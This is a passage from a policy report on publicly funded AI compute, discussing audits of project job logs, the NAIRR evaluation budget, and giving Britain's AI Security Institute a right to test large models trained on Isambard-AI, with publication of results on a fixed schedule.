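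An audit of use would compare the proposals for a sample of projects with their job logs. The NAIRR Task Force budgeted US$5 million a year for outside evaluation, which adds up to a little over 1% of its US$2.6 billion plan. An auditor could examine a few dozen projects for much less than US$5 million. The program body should not choose the sample, since it would be tempted to leave out its flagship project.

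### Giving a safety institute access

Britain has gone furthest in combining the roles of supplier and regulator, because the grant terms for Isambard-AI list the government's AI safety taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, among the machine's intended users. This gives the institute GPUs for its own research but doesn't entitle it to test models that others train on the machine.

DSIT could add that right for the largest projects. If the cut-off were 2.8 million GPU-hours, the minimum needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, a project would have to use all of Isambard-AI for three weeks to reach it. The institute might see one such project a year, or none. It would see many more at a Gigafactory, where the Commission can already evaluate the models under the AI Act.

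The institute would still be part of DSIT, which wants the machine to produce successes. India has the same problem because its safety institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission. Publishing all test results on a fixed schedule would make it harder for a ministry to hide a bad one. The institute could still withhold details that would help someone misuse the model.
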